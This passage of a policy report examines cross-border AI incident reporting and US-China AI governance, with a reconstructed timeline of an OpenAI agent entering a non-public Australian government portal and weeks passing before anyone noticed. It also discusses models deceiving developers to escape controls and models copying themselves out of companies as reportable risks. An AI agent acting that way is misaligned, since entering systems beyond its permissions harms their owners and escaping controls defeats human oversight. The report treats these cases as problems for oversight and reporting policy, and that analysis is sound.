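Governments can't warn each other about an incident or respond to it until someone detects it. OpenAI's agents had reached the open internet by 26 May, almost two months before the attack on Hugging Face became public, and an internal team noticed. OpenAI has admitted that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*).

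A model is fairly easy to contain while it runs on its developer's computers, because the developer can switch it off. If someone steals the model and runs it on rented machines in three countries, somebody has to persuade the owners of those machines to find it and shut it down, and no agreement specifies who that would be.

A World Internet Conference group assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found clear gaps in cross-border information exchange and joint exercises.

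### What companies must report, and to whom

| Rule | What counts | Deadline | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury caused by loss of control or by theft of or tampering with a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; police or another safety agency if the danger is imminent |
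| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| European Union, AI Act and code of practice | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; under the code, serious security breaches such as theft of a model | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the voluntary code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
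| China, cybersecurity incident rules of 2025 | Harm to networks, data or services, in four grades | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other operators, if the incident is serious enough | Cyberspace regulators, and the police for critical infrastructure |

The American laws cover less than summaries of them suggest. GCSP's article says that California requires reports of stolen model weights and loss of control, but the text of SB 53 requires them only if somebody dies or is injured. If someone stole a frontier model, that clause would not require a report until the model had hurt someone, when a warning would be much less useful.

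China's reporting deadlines are by far the shortest, but its rules cover cybersecurity in general. Whoever runs the affected network must report the incident, so the rules suit a hospital that suffers an attack better than a developer whose agents carried one out.

Reports made under these rules don't automatically reach other governments. California may forward reports to the federal government, but its law doesn't provide for sharing them with foreign governments. In China, reports go up a chain of Chinese officials. The EU's AI Office comes closest to an international system because it serves 27 countries, but it has no duty to alert countries outside the EU.

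The deadlines are also slow compared with the attacks. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that the time between someone detecting a software flaw and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. New York's 72 hours is about seven times as long as that, and California's 15 days is about 36 times as long. These deadlines suit a full report, but a victim needs a brief warning within hours, identifying which system to disconnect.

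### How Australia learned of an intrusion

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medicine spending got into the non-public part of an Australian government statistics portal. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) gives the date as 18 June. Documents the government later tabled in parliament put the intrusion at about 4–5 a.m. on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses the same documents to reconstruct what followed.

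| What happened | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent got into the portal | 18 June | |
| OpenAI had documented the intrusion | By 12 August | Up to 55 |
| OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal | 10 September | 29 |
| Australia's signals intelligence agency heard | 15 September | 5 |
| The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard | 19 September | 4 |
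| The prime minister told the public | 24 September | 5 |

OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. at an address meant for security tips from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the inbox also attracts hoaxes. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, in what the documents call a "daily sweep". The agency confirmed the flaw four days after that, took the portal offline and rated the incident "low" in impact.

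OpenAI could have used a meeting with Australia's deputy prime minister to report the intrusion sooner. Richard Marles met Sam Altman in California in early September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*. OpenAI had known about the intrusion for weeks by then, but the government got no formal notice until about a week after the meeting. The company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026). It also acknowledged that it should have told the government sooner and worked with it more promptly (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

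More than half of the 98 days passed before OpenAI had documented the intrusion. A 72-hour deadline counted from 12 August would have brought the email forward to 15 August, still 58 days after the agent got in. Better monitoring would have saved more time than a stricter deadline. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its current systems would have detected the activity and called staff to review it at once. Australia's security agencies had also missed the intrusion, and the government ordered an inquiry into why, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

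A deadline also helps only if the law covers the event. Nobody died or was injured in the Australian case, so SB 53 would probably not have required a report even to California.

The Australian government has promised to fix this. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of its review, and CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue. But the recommendations themselves create no duty and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes them as saying the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The prime minister expects national standards, due by the end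 of this year, to set out how companies must report. The government has not published the review's findings, so other countries can't learn much from them.

### Who heard first about the cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had told the US government first and that the public faced no immediate threat. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

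Other governments depended on Washington for information. The Americans briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record. The National Security Agency had already told the most sensitive American networks on 2 December to speed up their move to newer standards. A country that Washington chose not to brief would have had to rely on that public advice and the companies' statement three days later.

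The companies had good reasons for telling few people. Anyone who knew which algorithms were weak would know which ones to try to break, and telling more governments would make a leak more likely. The United States was also the obvious government to tell first, because much of the world uses its cryptographic standards.

But banks and ministries everywhere rely on the same kinds of algorithm, and whoever hears first can use the time to attack as well as defend. The National Security Agency, which does both, reportedly used the Windows flaw behind the WannaCry malware for years, and it warned Microsoft only after losing control of its hacking tool. Nothing suggests the agency has misused the new discovery, but a rival government would have no way to check.

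In the Australian case, the developer heard first, and the victim had to wait for an email. With the cryptographic weaknesses, the developers' home government heard soon afterwards and could decide which allies to tell. In both cases, a company chose whom to tell first. Most leading developers are American, so they will usually tell the US government first unless countries agree on something else.

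The reporting laws would not have helped here either. No model had escaped and nobody had suffered harm, so the discovery was probably not an "incident" under any of those laws. A warning system that covers only accidents would leave out dangerous discoveries, which may matter more to other countries than accidents do.

### A common definition and a severity scale

Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua. GCSP's article suggests a definition that would cover:

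- theft of model weights;
- autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm;
- failures of biological safeguards;
- deception that gets around safety measures;
- behaviour outside intended limits;
- significant loss of control.

It would give companies about 72 hours to report. This list fixes the main fault in SB 53, because a theft would count as an incident even if nobody had been hurt yet. But "behaviour outside intended limits" could include most of the tens of thousands of cases that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating. If one office received 20,000 cases a year, its staff would have to read about 55 a day.

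A severity scale would help governments decide which warnings to read first. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which dates from 1990, runs from 1 to 7, with 0 for events that don't matter for safety. Ratings depend on harm to people and the environment, damage inside the plant, and failures of safety measures that happened to hurt nobody.

The last criterion makes the scale useful for near misses. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold back the coolant. Nobody was hurt, but the event counts as level 3, a "serious incident". By the same logic, the Australian intrusion deserved more than a "low" rating, because an agent had ignored its limits and its developer hadn't noticed for weeks.

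The nuclear scale describes accidents well, but it is a poor way to warn people while one is happening. At Fukushima in 2011, Japan rated the accident 4 on 12 March, 5 on 18 March and 7 only on 12 April, a month after it began. The country that has the accident rates it, often with poor information and a reason to hope for the best.

For an alarm, the International Health Regulations are a better model. They ask a government four questions about an outbreak:

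1. Could its effect on public health be serious?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours, even if it doesn't yet know how bad the outbreak is.

Reporting under the International Health Regulations worked well in April 2009. The United States reported two children in California with a new strain of influenza, and the WHO declared an international emergency a week later. Reporting worked badly in December 2019, when the WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from public sources instead of a notification from Beijing. The WHO had to ask for details, and Chinese officials replied on 3 January. The regulations do not penalize governments for reporting late.

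Governments could combine the two models by using questions to decide whether to send a warning and a scale to decide who needs it. The levels below are only an illustration.

| Level | Example | Who hears, and how soon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents break rules inside the developer's own systems | The national AI security institute, in a regular summary |
| 2 | Agents enter an outside system without lasting harm, as in Australia | The victim and its government, within hours |
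| 3 | Someone steals a frontier model, or a model reveals a weakness in widely used cryptography | All participating governments, within a day |
| 4 | Many people die, or nobody can stop the agents | Every government, at once |

The United States left the WHO in January 2026, so it would be unlikely to accept a similar organisation for AI. But governments don't need a new organisation to use the same form and the same four levels.

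### Plans and exercises

A warning achieves little if the people who get it don't know what to do next. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and contain little about what happens when prevention fails. Although the policies include firm promises to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards, they have no plan for less clear-cut cases, such as a model that copies itself out of the company but can't improve itself further.

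Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans. An independent panel would write scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each state how they would respond, what would trigger that response and what resources they would commit. The registry's staff would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. For example, two companies might both count on the same cloud provider to shut down a stolen model, while the provider waits for a court order.

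The argument for sharing plans draws on experiments with games about climate change. When players don't know where the danger point lies, they stop contributing enough to avoid it, even if they all want to, partly because each doubts the others will act. Governments may never agree on how likely a disaster is, but they could still tell each other what they would do if one began.

Filing a plan is easy, and a company might not follow it in a crisis. Mengesha would make companies post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. A bond might influence a start-up, but it would have to be enormous to influence a company that spends hundreds of billions of dollars on computing.

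IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the Venice statement by Chinese and Western scientists, proposes that each country set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents. These authorities would write a global contingency plan together and agree on "tripwires", warning signs that would require them to act. An international body would make sure that countries adopted these measures, perhaps by making market access depend on adoption. Two years later, most of these measures have not been put in place.

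Exercises are an inexpensive way to find out whether a plan works. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs a large one every few years. In the June 2025 exercise, more than 75 countries spent 36 hours responding to a simulated accident at a Romanian power plant. A first exercise for AI could be far simpler. If OpenAI had sent Services Australia a test message in May, both would have learned that nobody read the inbox at night.

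But an exercise is wasted if nobody acts on the results. In 2016 Britain simulated an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus, and the report concluded that the country's plans would not cope with a severe one. The government did not publish the report until October 2020, about seven months after Britain's first covid-19 lockdown began.

### False alarms, secrecy and blame

Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a system's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards. Rating cases on a scale reduces this problem, because governments can send only the highest-rated ones abroad. If they sent the top 1% of 20,000 yearly cases, foreign officials would get about four a week. The health regulations also let the WHO pass early warnings to governments confidentially, so an alarm that proves false doesn't have to frighten the public.

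Companies and governments both have reasons to keep incidents quiet. While Australian officials were investigating, they worried that OpenAI would announce the intrusion before the government was ready. The agency's security chief planned to ask the company not to publish anything unless both sides agreed. A short delay is reasonable while staff repair a flaw, but a delay that suits both the company and the minister could last much longer. A fixed publication date would limit the delay.

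Reports can also show rivals where a country is weak. China's rules on software flaws, in force since 2021, forbid sharing information about unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If a Chinese laboratory's model found a flaw in a foreign power grid's software, the laboratory could therefore warn the software's maker but not the foreign government. A warning can sometimes leave out the dangerous details. The cryptography announcement did this fairly well by recommending a move to newer standards without revealing which of the old ones were weak. This is harder when the only useful advice is to repair one particular flaw.

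Liability may be the biggest obstacle to reporting. A company that reports an incident gives prosecutors evidence, and Australia's inquiry considered whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. Australia now expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties. American aviation has offered similar protection since the 1970s. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty, and the system has collected over two million reports. Protection for AI companies has to exclude deliberate and reckless conduct, or they could avoid penalties for it by reporting quickly.

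Countries can also suffer for reporting an incident honestly. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly reported the omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days dozens of governments had restricted flights from southern Africa, although the health regulations discourage unnecessary restrictions. If a government reported a dangerous escape by one of its companies' models, other countries might similarly ban the company's products. States could promise not to punish prompt reports, but the omicron case suggests that frightened governments would break the promise.

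### Why people who disagree about AI want incident reports

At the Security Council in September, four speakers with very different views asked for some form of reporting. Bengio, who fears loss of control, wanted a shared reporting mechanism. Altman wanted fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, with secure channels for warning of new threats. Amodei wanted countries to notify each other of incidents that matter for global security. Delangue, who warned against "fear-based narratives", wanted companies to share complete records of what their agents did.

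People and governments with different views on AI can each expect to gain from incident reporting. Someone who thinks AI is close to escaping human control expects the reports to prove it, while a sceptic expects them to show mostly ordinary security failures, such as weak passwords. Reporting doesn't limit how powerful a model can be, so it is a small burden on a leading developer compared with a licence or a cap. A government that wants to handle AI through its own laws can keep them and still receive warnings. Countries without frontier developers have the most to gain, since they hear about an intrusion only when a foreign company decides to tell them.

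Delangue and Altman agree less about who should see the reports. Delangue's records would let researchers everywhere study an attack, but they could also show criminals how to repeat it. Altman's secure channels would keep the details among governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts, but could easily leave out small countries. One compromise would be to warn affected governments privately within hours and publish the records once the flaws were fixed. That would have worked well in the Australian case, because Services Australia took its portal offline the same day it confirmed the flaw. It would work much less well for the cryptographic weaknesses, because replacing algorithms across the internet takes years.

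## Whether the United States and China can agree

Urgent warnings about frontier models would mostly come from the United States or China, because companies there build most of the models. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, and after their presidents met in November, American officials also spoke of joint safeguards. Neither government has published much about how the channel or the safeguards would work, and they are in a dispute over chips.

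### What an agreement could do without them

The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers, by the figures given earlier. If every other country signed a treaty on training powerful models, it would cover about 10% of that computing power. The treaty would cover about 85% if only China refused to sign, and about 25% if only the United States refused.

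Given those numbers, China's absence would matter much less. But the United States is very unlikely to accept limits that leave China free to catch up, so it would probably stay out of a treaty that didn't include China.

If the United States and China do not agree, other countries could still screen DNA orders, warn each other about incidents, set conditions for AI products sold in their markets, and have a treaty text ready. Neither power joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, yet legal trade in the mines almost stopped. AI is a harder case, because giving up mines at least makes a country's own fields safer, but giving up building frontier models does not protect it from models built elsewhere.

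The Netherlands and Taiwan also have leverage over both powers. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. But both places depend heavily on the United States for their defence, so they are unlikely to use that leverage against it.

### What the two governments have said since 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the early exchanges' results as modest.

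The best-known result came that November in Lima, where Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the point in similar words. They gave up little by agreeing, since neither had announced any plan to let a machine make that decision, and they set up no way to verify compliance. Even so, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September summit, calls it the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached.

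The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of government in Washington. A former official quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) urged the incoming Trump team to continue them but found little interest. The administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

At the Beijing summit in May, Trump and Xi discussed what Trump called "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep terrorists from getting the most advanced models. China then confirmed a formal dialogue. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that both countries were worried about terrorists and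 criminal gangs.

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that before Xi's visit to Washington in September, American negotiators proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. At the summit, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

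The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times (2026), Xi wanted the two sides to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The next day Trump told reporters that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but did not say what they would restrict (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Trump had already spoken of "guardrails" in May, although KJZZ calls this a new move.

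Bessent went further the same day, saying that both presidents wanted people involved in any military decision AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### Where the two accounts differ

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September | "Super Intelligence" dialogue, next session "by November 2026" | AI dialogue, next session "in November 2026" | Who leads it and how often they meet |
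| Incident channel, September | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | What an incident is and who answers |
| Safeguards, November | "Joint guardrails" | Closer communication and coordination on safety risks | What they would restrict, and from when |
| Armed forces, November | People must take part in military decisions | AI must stay under human control; no mention of armed forces | Which decisions, and how closely people must be involved |

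The September texts match closely except for one term. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence", but the next day's Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), kept to "AI". The word hardly matters, but the discrepancy is a reason to check any American description of what Xi accepted against the Chinese one.

The military understanding is much weaker evidence than the Lima statement because, for now, it rests on one American official's account of a conversation. No written statement after the talks mentioned the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A Czech report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, says the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems.

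Bessent also described the rule in two ways. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions", and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a person would react too slowly. The first version would forbid automatic fire, but the second probably wouldn't.

Neither version specifies how much a person must do. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves 200 targets an hour, for example, would be involved in every decision but would mostly be accepting what the machine recommended.

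**What counts as an incident, and who answers**

In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the September agreement covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who sits at each end. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a runaway agent was not a deliberate attack.

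The Australian intrusion, which OpenAI took up to 55 days to document, shows how hard that could be. If the agent had entered a Chinese government portal instead, and Chinese security staff had found it within a month, Washington might have denied an attack it knew nothing about, and Beijing would have had little reason to believe the denial.

Governments can therefore warn each other only as quickly as companies report to them. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that Chinese officials had asked whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough, according to ThePrint. That's a sensible question to ask before relying on an American warning, though it may also be a debating point.

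A hotline also helps only if both sides answer it. The two defence ministries have had a direct line since 2008. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his counterpart, and Beijing refused. Chinese officials have tended to treat such calls as a favour to withdraw during a dispute, which is when American officials most want them.

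### Chips, suspicion and domestic politics

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. In mid-November it extended the restrictions to Chinese companies that rent such chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. Five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, now need licences for advanced chips.

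The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Under the assumptions used earlier for training runs, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform $10^{26}$ operations, but only about four months to train a model like DeepSeek's V3. The rule can hold back a Chinese company that wants to train a frontier model on rented chips, but it does little about smaller models, which can also be dangerous.

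The US rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures that week, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. At the end of the month, Beijing announced export controls on some robots. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German market report, cites Reuters as saying that restrictions on selected AI products will follow. If those products include models, joint testing could become harder.

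Chip controls and safety agreements don't have to conflict. The new rule pushes suppliers to find out who owns a data centre's customers, and an agreement on large training runs would need much the same information. But at present only Washington benefits from that information. Without the same information about American companies, China would see such checks only as a way to hold it back.

The United States and China each suspect the other of using talk of safety to slow a rival's progress. After the September summit, Trump said of the Chinese, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading", according to CBS News. Lewis shares that suspicion. The Chinese state press, in turn, said Amodei's plan for a slowdown was meant to hold China back.

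American officials also fear theft. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) mentions a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. This fear makes it hard to give Chinese experts access to an American model, even for a safety test. Some Americans also see the talks as a source of intelligence. Former officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said the talks offer valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This is a good argument in Washington for holding the talks, but it also gives Chinese officials good reason to say very little in them.

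Trump wants to keep the American lead in AI, which he put at a year to a year and a half. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Trump's confidence in that lead also gives him more room to approve talks. A leader who feels safe can agree to talk and still see little reason to share technology.

The American government is divided too. KJZZ reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours selling chips to China and that Bessent takes a harder line. Yet Bessent is also the main American voice on the AI channel, where he is offering Chinese negotiators cooperation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that his own department and the National Security Council wrote the chip rule, the newest restriction. WilmerHale's *US Government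 Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets that unusual credit as a sign of a split over whether to issue the rule at all.

A new Congress takes office in January, and its Democrats want stricter chip controls. Some of them also want binding limits on AI itself, so pressure from Congress could make it harder to reach an agreement on trade but easier to reach one on safety. Outsiders can see much less of the disagreements within China's government.

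### A game with two players

A simple game helps separate the promises these two governments could keep from the ones they probably couldn't. Each side chooses to hold back or to race. The illustrative numbers show how much one side values each outcome.

| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Here both sides like mutual restraint best, because winning a race to a technology they can't control is worth less than avoiding the race. But a side that holds back alone gets the worst result. Let $p$ be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is worth $4p$ on average, and racing is worth $3p + 2(1-p) = 2 + p$. Holding back is better only when

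$$4p > 2 + p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Two governments could both prefer restraint and still race because each thinks the other is only 60% likely to hold back. Better information about each other's intentions could prevent this.

If racing alone is instead worth 5, because the winner expects a decisive military or commercial advantage, the expected value of racing is $2 + 3p$. This is more than $4p$, the expected value of holding back, for every possible $p$. Even a country certain that the other will hold back does better by racing, which is then worth 5 rather than 4. Game theorists call the first situation a stag hunt and the second a prisoner's dilemma.

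Different rules on AI change different payoffs. In the next table, each country still gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race, where "racing" means ignoring the rule.

| Rule | Racing alone | Holding back alone | When holding back is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop models from helping terrorists make pathogens | 3 | 2.5 | Always |
| Isolate and monitor risky models during tests | 3 | 1 | If the other side is more than 50% likely to do the same |
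| Limit how capable models may become | 5 | 0 | Never |

A country that stops its own models from helping terrorists is somewhat safer even if its rival does nothing, so it can adopt this rule without trusting the rival. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, argues that neither country benefits if small groups gain the power to misuse biology. Each country also has its own reason to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, because it would suffer too if its machines started a war by mistake. Limits on spying with AI are harder to agree on, because each side gains from spying whatever the other does.

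This is also why participants in such talks put little emphasis on trust. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman says that unofficial US-China discussions, now seven years old, are based on mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

A lead makes restraint less attractive. If American officials expect to win a race and value mutual racing at 3 instead of 2, racing is worth 3 to them whatever China does. In the first game, they would then have to be more than 75% sure that China would hold back for restraint to be the better choice.

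Inspections can make agreement possible even in the hardest case. Suppose racing alone yields 5, but inspectors have a 50% chance of exposing a cheat before it gains anything, after which both sides race and get 2. On average, racing alone then yields 3.5 and holding back alone yields 1. As in the first game, holding back is the better choice if the other side is more than two-thirds likely to hold back too. Reliable inspections are far more important for a limit on capability than for a rule about terrorists, and also much harder to arrange.

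Officials in real governments disagree about the likely gains and losses from restraint. Governments also decide repeatedly whether to hold back, which makes restraint easier because each side can punish a breach later. The threat of punishment is less reassuring if one side thinks a short lead would become permanent.

### What Cold War arms control suggests

The September agreement most resembles the direct link that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after a crisis in which messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. The two governments could use the link to talk but did not have to tell each other anything.

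In 1971, eight years after agreeing to set up their hotline, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a nuclear war. They also promised to say if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, and to give advance notice of certain missile launches. Both governments therefore knew roughly what counted as an incident and when they had to call. The United States and China have agreed on a communication link but have published nothing like the 1971 promises.

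In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea, with yearly meetings to review complaints. The United States and China signed a looser version, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, in 1998. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends a standing AI dialogue that draws on the 1998 agreement. The paper concludes that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful.

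The maritime talks are a fair model, but their narrow agenda did not protect them from an unrelated dispute. China suspended them in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. They are running now, and The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that officials met in Shanghai on 18–20 November, two weeks after separate talks in Washington on crisis communications.

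Rivals have also helped each other with safety. In 1962 a Pentagon official publicly described the electronic locks that the United States was putting on its nuclear weapons, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would copy them. Bessent wants to exchange best practices for testing models before release, which follows the same reasoning. Sharing works best for safeguards that don't reveal how to build the weapon, but a method for detecting a model's dangerous abilities may reveal a good deal about those abilities.

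The Cold War is less encouraging about limits on capability. Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan for atomic energy when only the United States had the bomb, and the two sides first limited their missiles when their arsenals were roughly comparable. Limits are hard to agree on while one country leads, because the other won't agree to stay behind and the leader sees little to gain from stopping. If the same holds for AI, serious limits may have to wait until China catches up, or until both governments fear the technology more than they fear each other.

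Unlike Cold War warheads, which governments owned, frontier models belong to companies, so a president who promises restraint has to impose it on firms that may lobby against it. The United States and the Soviet Union also traded very little, while American and Chinese officials negotiate over AI, tariffs, rare earths and chips at the same summits. Trade gives both countries a reason to keep talking, but either could also demand trade concessions in return for a safety promise.

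### Signs that agreement is deepening

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi will come, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The German market report lists AI regulation, trade and Taiwan among the expected subjects. Parts of the two countries' trade truce expire on 10 January, so tariffs will probably take up most of the meeting.

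Written agreements would be the easiest progress. The two governments could publish the same definition of an incident in both languages, name the offices at each end of the channel and say how often the dialogue will meet. They could also finish the memorandum on military crises, which The Korea Times says has moved slowly because American officials disagree about it. If the governments only promise guardrails again in Miami, it would be the third such promise since May.

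Using the channel would be better evidence than any text. A test call would show whether somebody answers, and a joint exercise would show whether that person knows what to do. It would be much stronger evidence if one government used the channel to admit, before the other found out, that an AI agent from one of its companies had entered the other's systems.

The agreement should also survive disputes over other issues, which the maritime talks did not. Officials would keep meeting on AI even after a new chip restriction or an arms sale to Taiwan. The strongest sign of cooperation would be one government giving up an advantage to warn the other. A government that finds a weakness in software both countries use can quietly repair its own systems and use the weakness to spy on the other country. If it warned its rival instead, the two countries would have moved well beyond promises that were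 in their interest anyway.
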